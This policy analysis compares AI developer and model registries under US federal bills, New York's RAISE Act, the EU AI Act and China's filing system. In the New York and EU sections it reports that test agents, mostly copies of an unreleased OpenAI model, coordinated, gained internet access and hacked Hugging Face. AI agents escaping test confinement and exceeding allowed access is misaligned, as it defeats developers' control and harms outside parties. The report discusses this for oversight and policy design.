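The table scores each proposal on five features of the scholars' registry. "Partly" means that officials would collect something similar for another purpose, or that the feature would cover only some developers. The scores for the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts are based on Hashim and colleagues' description.

| Proposal | Entries by model | Confidential technical disclosure | No substantive standards | Bar on using unregistered models | One national register |
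|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Romney group's framework and bill (2024) | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| CLEAR Act (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blackburn draft (2026) | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (2026) | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
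| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |

The FRONTIER Act gets a "No" on standards because it would have officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, although developers could register without meeting them. The revised version is closer to the scholars' design on standards but further from it on the last point, because states could keep their own registers.

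Congress could most easily turn the FRONTIER Act into a registry of models by amending its disclosure statement. It could require large developers to list each frontier model they release, with its compute and a unique identifier, and the Under Secretary could publish the identifiers. Developers already have this information. Requiring business customers to check the list would be a bigger change, because it would extend the bill from a few AI companies to every firm that buys from them.

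## What does New York's register of AI developers require?

New York has passed a law of the kind Congress is still debating. From 1 January 2027, the largest AI developers must file their names, addresses, owners and contacts with a state office before they build or offer frontier models in the state. The filing contains no facts about the models, but the requirement is probably the closest American law has come to the registry Hadfield and her co-authors proposed.

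Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Hochul thought the original bill's broad duties were not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the Act's main text and brought it closer to California's law.

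The earlier version banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, PYMNTS reported. It also required an annual outside audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final version has neither provision, which puts New York close to Hadfield's position of collecting information before setting standards, although Hochul's stated concern was clarity.

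### Who must register

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

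A developer that earns $450 million in 2026 and passes $500 million in March 2027 wouldn't have to register until January 2028. A laboratory with billions from investors but few sales could stay off the register for years. But a small laboratory controlled by a large retailer would have to count the retailer's revenue. Universities in New York are exempt for their academic research.

A single model above the compute threshold is enough to put a developer on the register, and the Act sets no date after which an old model stops counting. More efficient training therefore affects this register less than it would affect a register of models. For example, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, but a single larger one would put the company on the register.

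### What the developer files

Developers register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, just over seven weeks before the deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York requires each developer to file a "disclosure statement" giving its business names, its main address and New York offices, its major owners, and three contacts. The contents are almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement, which Obernolte introduced four months after New York's amendments. Both use ownership thresholds of 5% for private companies and 50% for listed ones, so a developer that goes public could stop naming an investor with a 12% stake.

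Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if they transfer ownership of a frontier model or the reported facts change materially. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department divides the full cost of administering the Act among the large developers "in pro rata shares", so there is no fixed fee. If the work cost $6 million a year and six developers registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. But the Act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, so the department might charge companies with more revenue more.

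DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. As with the federal bill, it is unclear whether the list will include the developers' owners. The Act exempts incident reports, but not disclosure statements, from New York's freedom of information law. A journalist could therefore request a disclosure statement, and DIGIT would need another ground, such as protecting trade secrets, to refuse.

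Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register. Neither that article nor EconoTimes reported how many companies had registered, and the Act sets no date for the first published list.

### What happens to a developer that does not register

A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. If it does, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file, after notice and a hearing, and collect its unpaid share of the costs. The same daily fine applies to a developer that fails to correct false information.

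New York's daily fine adds up to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. A fine of 1% of revenue, modeled on the 2024 design, would be $5 million for the same company. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is ten times New York's.

The $1 million fines that Chip Dispatch's headline links to the portal come from a different section. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a document the Act requires, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement is arguably such a document. If a court agreed, the attorney general could seek the larger penalty as well as DIGIT's.

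DIGIT has no express power to suspend a registration, a power that Hadfield wants a registry to have. The attorney general might still get a court order against a developer that refused to register, because another New York law allows such orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

### Registration and the Act's other duties

Most of the useful information about models comes from the Act's other requirements:

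| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Every two years, or after certain changes | Officials; the public sees at least the developer's name |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Everyone |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the time of release | Everyone |
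| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Officials |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Normally every three months | Authorised officials |

In a safety framework, the developer explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased weights. The Act sets no minimum level of safety, but the developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek the $1 million fine if it doesn't.

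A company can register without having a framework. The register still helps DIGIT with enforcement by showing which companies owe frameworks and quarterly summaries, whom to contact, and who pays for the office.

Smaller frontier developers don't register, so DIGIT has to find them by other means. They must still report incidents, but the Act fines only large developers for failing to report.

The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

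The definition of an incident is narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. The agents found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

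New York's law might not require a developer to report a similar event in 2027. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is as high as the FRONTIER Act's. Otherwise, the developer would have to report the event only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

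From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report containing anonymised information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the Act. Hadfield describes a similar path from disclosure to later rules, but DIGIT's evidence comes mainly from incident reports, not the register.

### A register of companies, without their models

Suppose a developer registers in December 2026, then releases model B in March 2027 and B2 in June. Neither release changes the developer's entry. A hospital in Buffalo that looks up B on DIGIT's list will find, at most, the name of the company that made it.

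New York's Act requires only large frontier developers to file, and their customers have no duty to check that they have. A hospital or bank can lawfully buy a model from an unregistered developer, so staying off the register doesn't cut a developer off from its customers the way it would under the 2024 design.

New York's register applies earlier than the scholars' proposed registry would. A developer must register before it develops a frontier model in the state, even if it never sells the model.

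As under the FRONTIER Act, officials could compile a list of many models from the reports that developers must publish with each release. But developers must report only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not have needed a report, even though Anthropic would probably have to register.

DIGIT might be able to fix this without a new statute. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT can consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could ask registered developers to list every model they offer and its compute. A developer might object that the legislature chose to list only facts about companies. It would be harder for DIGIT to impose a duty on buyers this way, because the Act regulates developers.

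### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains no register. Its requirements for safety frameworks and reports on new models are identical to New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main differences are that California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, and that they report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Californian officials can read the published frameworks, but they have no official list of the companies that should have written one.

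Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Chip Dispatch's list of key points about the three laws mentions registration only for New York, which is only weak evidence that Illinois has no register.

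### Can a state enforce a register?

McKernon and colleagues recommended national registries because enforcement "would likely be difficult below a national administration". The government would have to fine developers and make a wide range of customers check for registration. McKernon and colleagues also expected local registers to be quicker to set up, since fewer parties have to agree. New York opened its register while the federal bills were still pending, which supports that expectation.

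It doesn't yet test the first, because New York left out the customer checks. The rest is fairly easy to enforce against the best-known developers, because they are easy to identify, they want customers in New York, and filing is little burden for them. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the Department of Financial Services also has a reputation for enforcing its cybersecurity rules aggressively.

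A more demanding state register might drive some companies away. When the same department introduced a licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, the exchange Kraken stopped serving New Yorkers. An AI developer is unlikely to leave because it has to list its owners and a few telephone numbers, but it might if New York demanded confidential test results.

The state also has few people to do the work. Its AI office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The attorney general's new AI unit was still hiring in November. This staff may be enough to process a handful of company filings, but a register of models would need people who could judge whether the technical figures were plausible.

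New York could probably make customers in at least one industry check that their AI suppliers have registered. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules already require them to vet outside suppliers. It could try adding registration to those checks. It could not reach a New Jersey hospital or a foreign developer with no assets in New York, although a federal agency would also struggle to collect a fine from that developer.

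If many states set up registers, developers would have to file similar forms in each. Refiling company details would be a nuisance, and refiling model entries that needed updating twice a year would be a much greater burden. Narayan suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and a shared platform could reduce duplication if other states accepted those documents.

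New York may soon add to these requirements. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second law would require audits by state-licensed firms and might limit the computing power that AI companies use. Those rules would test a state's power over developers far more than the register does.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or *preempt*, state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state transparency rules, probably including New York's register, since it requires disclosure from the same companies.

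The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, which could lead to a dispute over whether New York's register is stronger than the federal one. New York's register covers some developers that the July bill's would miss, because it applies regardless of how much they spend on AI. But its fines are lower, and developers must renew less often.

If both registers were in force, a developer that filed with the federal one would still have to file with New York's. The Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports if developers send the state copies, but it has no similar provision for registration.

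Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court. Developers might argue that requiring them to publish a safety framework is compelled speech. The register would be easier to defend, because states have long required out-of-state companies to register before doing business. If a court struck down the publishing duties, the Act's severability clause would keep the rest in force.

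Preempting the whole Act would do more damage, because DIGIT would lose both the developers' filings and the payments that fund its work on AI.

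## What do the European Union's registers record?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets up a public database of *high-risk systems*, meaning AI products for sensitive purposes such as sorting job applications. It also requires developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their most powerful general-purpose models. This second scheme is much closer to the registry that Hadfield and her co-authors proposed.

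| | High-risk database | Notification of powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Products for sensitive uses | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Who files | The company selling the product, and public bodies that use it | The developer |
| When | Before sale or use | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will qualify |
| What the public sees | Most entries, but not those for police and migration | A list of the models |
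| Start date | In practice, 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

### The database of high-risk systems

A system counts as high-risk because of how it is used, regardless of the size of the model behind it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan.

Suppose a company in Lyon builds a CV-sorting tool on a general-purpose model called A. Before selling the tool, the company must register itself and the tool in the EU database. The public entry gives the tool's name and purpose, the countries where it is on sale, its instructions for use, and a short description of its data and how it works. But it has no specific field for the model the tool runs on. If officials found a dangerous flaw in model A, they couldn't rely on the database to find the products built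 on it.

Article 49 of the Act requires public bodies, such as public job centres, to register themselves and their use of a high-risk system, but a private employer that buys the tool doesn't have to register. Public bodies also may not use a system that should be in the database but isn't. The registry proposals rely on this kind of check by buyers, though the EU limits it to the public sector.

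Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead of the EU one. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section of the EU register that only certain officials can open, and they contain less than public entries. The supplier of a border-control system states its purpose but, unlike the supplier of a CV sorter, doesn't describe its data or how it works.

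### The 2026 changes

In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, doesn't list the registration article among the postponed rules. But it does postpone the rules that define the high-risk categories, and companies have to register only systems in those categories, so registration can have little effect before December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products start later, on 2 August 2028, but those systems don't go into the database.

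Suppliers have longer to register products that are already on sale. If the Lyon company lawfully sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without registering until it significantly changes the design. Suppliers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they don't change the design.

A company can also decide that its product isn't high-risk even though it belongs to a listed field, for example because it only reformats CVs. It must still register that decision. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but the European Parliament and the member states put it back, according to a law-firm briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They did remove two items from the form, the summary of the company's reasons and the countries where the product is sold. The public will see which exemption a company claims but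 not why, although national authorities can request the full assessment.

A model registry could adopt this idea by requiring developers just below the threshold to file a one-line claim of exemption. A hospital using the public lookup could then tell an exempt model from an illegal one.

### The duty to notify

A general-purpose model has *systemic risk* under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the main threshold in the 2024 design and in New York's law, so it covers models that neither of those would, including model A at 7.2 × 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules, lists criteria such as the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it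 can use. The biology model C probably wouldn't be covered at all, because it isn't general-purpose.

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law, but the Parliament or the member states can block the change by objecting within three months. Either can extend that period to six months.

The EU duty applies to foreign developers and to free models. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company puts a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even without charge. A Chinese company that offered its weights to European businesses would have to notify the Commission, but a European bank that downloaded them would not have to check that the company had notified it. The 2023 proposal left the status of free downloads unclear.

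### One model, from training run to list

Suppose an American developer settles its plans for model A on 1 March 2027 and starts a 90-day training run that day. It intends to sell the model in Europe from 1 September.

1. **Notification.** Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This developer planned for 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so it has until 15 March. Even if it had somehow not known, it would pass 10^25 operations on about the 13th day and would have to notify by about the 27th, with most of the training still to come.
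2. **Objection.** The developer can argue in its notification that model A, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. This is hard to show in March, because the model doesn't exist yet and has no test results. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status.
3. **Documentation.** The developer records the model's architecture, parameters, training data, compute, energy use and test results. It gives this file to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, if the office asks for it. By release, it must also publish a summary of the training content and give companies that build on the model, like the one in Lyon, the information they need.
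4. **Listing.** The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, under the European Commission's *Article 52*. The law sets no deadline for adding a model and doesn't specify what the list should show about it.

If the Commission had designated the model by its own decision, the developer could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons.

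Officials would hear about model A almost six months before its release, far earlier than under the 2024 design. But they would automatically receive less information, since most of the technical file stays with the developer until officials request it. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each such model. Most of the relevant companies have signed, though Meta refused.

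The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so a developer might never have to report a model it kept for its own researchers. The registry designs have the same gap. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, criticises the Act's exclusion. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased OpenAI model.

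### Does the 2023 contrast still hold?

Hadfield and colleagues wrote that, unlike the EU's draft, their plan would require developers to disclose only to government and would attach no other duties to registration.

Negotiators dropped the public entries for foundation models from the final Act, so the first difference has mostly disappeared. Technical details now go to the Commission, which must keep trade secrets confidential. The public gets a list of models, much like the public lookup in the 2024 design.

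The main exception is the summary of training content, which all developers of general-purpose models must publish, whether or not their models have systemic risk. McKernon and colleagues would keep confidential what developers report about training data.

The second difference remains, and it is large. Besides notifying the Commission, the developer of model A must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, test whether it can be made to misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The risks include chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

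These duties depend on the model, so a developer can't avoid them by failing to notify the Commission. But by notifying, a developer identifies itself to the Commission as subject to them. A developer whose model is near the compute threshold therefore has more reason to dispute its compute figure than it would if it only had to file a confidential form.

The penalties also differ. The registry designs would deprive an unregistered developer of customers by placing a duty on buyers. The EU places no such duty on private buyers and acts against the developer instead. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a start-up with no revenue can be fined up to €15 million. The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a model that runs on the developer's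 own servers, this would have much the same effect as de-registration.

### The missing list

As of early December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify began, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or a count of the notifications, so outsiders can't tell how many developers have notified it.

The list may be long when it is published. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update this threshold, which dates from 2023, but it hadn't committed to doing so. The Commission had already announced six expert reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

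In September, journalists asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A published list would have answered at least part of that question.

### Enforcement since August 2026

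For the first year the Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand information and access to models, order safety measures and impose fines. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

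The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The office must therefore have had at least a working list of those developers, whether or not it has published one. 虎嗅网 reported that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not name them all. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any of them or recalled a model.

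The best evidence on compliance concerns the public summaries of training content. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, found 39 summaries five days after enforcement began and estimated that another 20 were missing, so about a third of the models that needed a summary apparently lacked one. The count leaves out older models, whose developers have until August 2027 to publish theirs. Researchers could check this because the summaries are public, but nobody outside the Commission can do the same for notifications.

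In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger developers had hesitated to share information, including the training summaries, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex. Both pieces of evidence mostly describe how developers behaved before the Commission could fine them. They give reason not to rely on goodwill, but they don't yet show how well penalties work. They also concern a document that competitors and copyright holders can read, so companies might be more willing to file a confidential entry.

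The EU has produced little evidence about what a register would cost if it carried no other duties. A notification mainly requires a compute estimate that the developer already has, and the duties that follow are the expensive part. The 2026 amendments describe the high-risk rules as more burdensome than expected, but attribute this to delays in standards and in setting up national authorities, not to the database.

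### What officials have done with the information

The AI Office has used what developers told it to press them for better safety practices, and it could send its August questions to the right companies. But in July the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office would not have learned of an experiment inside a company from a list of released models, but it might have from an incident report if the law covered unreleased models.

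Knowing that a model exists also doesn't let officials test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months later than selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

The high-risk database will depend partly on national authorities, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be. The Commission is in charge of general-purpose models, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that received a request in August.

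## How does China's filing system work?

Companies in China must put their AI services on record with the government before opening them to the public. Hadfield's 2026 essay mentions this system only in a footnote. The Chinese term, *beian*, means placing something on file, and officials have long kept files on building projects, books and websites. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, most of these filings require only basic details and are explicitly not licences. But for chatbots, officials also test the model and can keep it off the market until they are satisfied.

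### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and polices online content, built the system in stages. The agency began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the news stories, videos or products an app shows each user. The Communist Party worried that apps such as ByteDance's Toutiao were weakening its control over what people read. From March 2022, companies had to file details of influential algorithms within ten working days of starting a service.

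The published entries revealed very little. For example, the social network Weibo explained that it compiled its list of trending searches by adding up three kinds of popularity and multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Officials received more detail. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies had to name every dataset they had used for training, say whether the algorithm took in personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They did not have to hand over their code.

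In January 2023 the registry expanded to cover algorithms that generate text, images, audio or video. It gained a separate form for companies that supply the technology to other businesses, so Baidu filed its Ernie model twice, once for its public chatbot and once for its business products.

The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, required companies to follow the same filing procedure and carry out a security assessment. In practice, the regulator created a second, much tougher filing for services open to the public. It later added a lighter registration, handled by local offices, for products that call a model already on file.

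| Track | What it covers | What officials do | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Recommendation, search, ranking, scheduling and generative algorithms | Check an online form | 5,822 algorithms (November 2025) |
| Generative AI filing | Chatbots, image generators and similar public services | Test the model and ask for changes | 1,245 services (October 2026) |
| Local registration | Products that call a filed model | Keep a record, with a simpler check | 955 products or functions (October 2026) |

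The first count comes from Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, and the other two come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The tracks overlap because a chatbot usually goes through both the algorithm registry and the tougher filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filings and 435 local registrations at the end of 2025. Over the next ten months, filings grew by two-thirds and local registrations more than doubled.

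### How a company files a chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

1. **Trigger.** The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". The rules don't define these phrases, but in practice they cover all public-facing AI services, including those developed abroad. The model's size and training compute don't matter. If the developer of the invented biology model C sold it only to a few laboratories, it probably wouldn't have to file.
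2. **Algorithm registry.** The company completes the online form, giving its business licence, the person responsible for the algorithm, its data sources, the model's architecture and its self-assessment.
3. **Generative AI filing.** It then submits a longer self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions.
4. **Testing.** The company gives the provincial internet office accounts for testing the chatbot. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
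5. **Number.** Once officials accept the filing, the service gets a number and its name appears on a public list.
6. **Updates.** The company must report any change to its filed information within ten working days.

This account of the testing comes mainly from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk whose pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, spoke to Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing, and practice may vary by province. Some also said that the regulator had outsourced tests to other organisations.

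If a travel agency later builds a booking assistant on the chatbot's API, the agency needs only the local registration, but it must display the underlying model's name and number in the product or on its details page so customers can see which model the assistant runs on. The EU's database of high-risk systems has no specific field for this information.

### The question banks

The company must test its own model before officials do. A draft standard from October 2023 required acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts, on topics such as ideology, politics, race and gender. The version completed in February 2024 kept the 90% threshold and required a bank of at least 2,000 questions, from which testers draw at least 1,000.

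The 2024 version also requires two banks of at least 500 questions each to test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid every political subject.

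A national standard that took effect in 2025 is now the practical benchmark for filings, according to Pi and colleagues. It covers audits of training data, monitoring of the model's output and risk management after release. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify what companies submit.

### Waiting times and penalties

Officials have 30 working days to accept or reject a complete form for the algorithm registry. The tougher filing has no typical processing time, because the wait depends on how many rounds of changes officials want. The government publishes only successful filings, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. A company could therefore be stuck for months without appearing in any statistics.

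The wait for approval varies widely. Baidu's Ernie Bot opened fully to the public in September 2023 after the government approved its filing, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024). The measures had taken effect only weeks earlier. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 but were cleared in China only in July 2026, according to Tate (2026) in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. Apple was reportedly working with Baidu and Alibaba to offer them, so finding partners and adapting the product may have caused some of the delay.

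A company that skips the filing risks a fine or an order to take its service down. The regulator can sweep for unfiled services and is most likely to target those with many users or illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Prosecutors have charged the founder of one AI service, Alien Chat, over pornographic content the AI generated, not for failing to file.

App stores do much of the enforcement. Apple removed more than 100 generative AI apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the interim measures took effect. Some stores now require an algorithm registration number before listing a new app. This resembles the buyer checks in the scholars' proposed registry, but regulators can supervise a few large stores much more easily than thousands of business customers.

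### What officials learned from the registry

China's algorithm registry came before several rounds of AI regulation, so it is the strongest available test of Hadfield's claim that registration helps governments write later rules. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has traced where those rules came from.

The registry made later rules easier to administer. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) calls it "regulatory scaffolding" because each new regulation could add requirements to an existing filing system. The rules on synthetic content and generative AI both did so. In 2025, officials added the labelling of AI-generated content to the registration procedures. The rules for human-like chatbots, issued in April 2026, are part of the same series of regulations. According to the University of Cologne, they treat emotional dependence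 as a risk in its own right. The first human-like chatbot service completed its filing that autumn.

Officials also learned by dealing with companies. At one early meeting about ByteDance's algorithms, they understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff resorted to metaphors. Sheehan thinks such meetings were awkward but probably necessary, because they showed officials which skills they lacked and whom to ask.

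There is much less evidence that the contents of the filings shaped the rules. The regulator published its draft rules on synthetic content in January 2022, before the registry opened. Concern about deepfakes had prompted the draft, and Tencent had popularised its central term, "deep synthesis". Protections for food-delivery workers in the recommendation rules followed a 2020 magazine exposé. Sheehan attributes the generative AI draft of April 2023 to ChatGPT, although it came after a year of filings.

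The technical standard is the rule most likely to have grown out of filings. Officials and companies first worked out informally whether each model was safe enough to release, and the draft standard then set out specific tests. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal law might follow. This sequence suggests that filings influenced the standard, but it doesn't show that officials took any particular test from a filing.

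Officials may also have learned from the filings how much work they could handle. In 2024 a lawyer said the regulator was struggling with the number of applications and considering thorough reviews only for riskier models. That August, the regulator's head promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. Local registration for products built on filed models fits that aim, since officials don't have to repeat a full review of the same model.

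Pi and colleagues write that the registry helps the authorities spot emerging risks and guide policy. But they worked from public documents and acknowledge that they couldn't easily observe how officials check filings in practice. Sheehan was more cautious in 2023, leaving open whether the information companies disclosed would be useful.

The filing system selects services for their influence on the public, so it isn't designed to identify the most capable models, which are the ones Hadfield wants governments to see. The public entries also suggest this limit. By November 2025, Tencent had 33 algorithms on the list and DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared seven months before the model that made the company famous. Officials had more detail than the public.

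### Is the filing a licence?

Scholars disagree about how strict China's filing system is. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's AI rules help the industry more than they restrain it, and cites lawyers who said many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan concluded that officials had begun treating registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

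Part of the disagreement comes from treating the separate tracks as one. The original algorithm registry is mostly a formality, and companies can even profit from it, since Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm. Local registration is also light. But a company with its own public chatbot can't lawfully launch it until officials have tested the model and accepted the filing, which makes that filing effectively a licence. The state-owned China Daily used the word "approved" in its 2026 headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*.

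China moved from filing to approval without a new licensing law. The 2022 rules let a company file after its service had started, and the 2023 measures referred back to those rules. Officials gained the power to approve services by withholding the filing number that companies needed to operate. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and tests. An American agency that withheld registrations this way without authority from Congress could be challenged in court.

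China may eventually make the arrangement explicit. Its legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has drafted a model law that includes licences for high-risk AI.

### Which parts depend on content control?

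Convergence Analysis judged in 2024 that China's registry was primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. That purpose determines which services must file and much of what officials test. Generative AI must reflect "core socialist values", and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected testers to focus mainly on content. A registry meant to track compute and dangerous capabilities would not need the keyword lists or many of the test questions.

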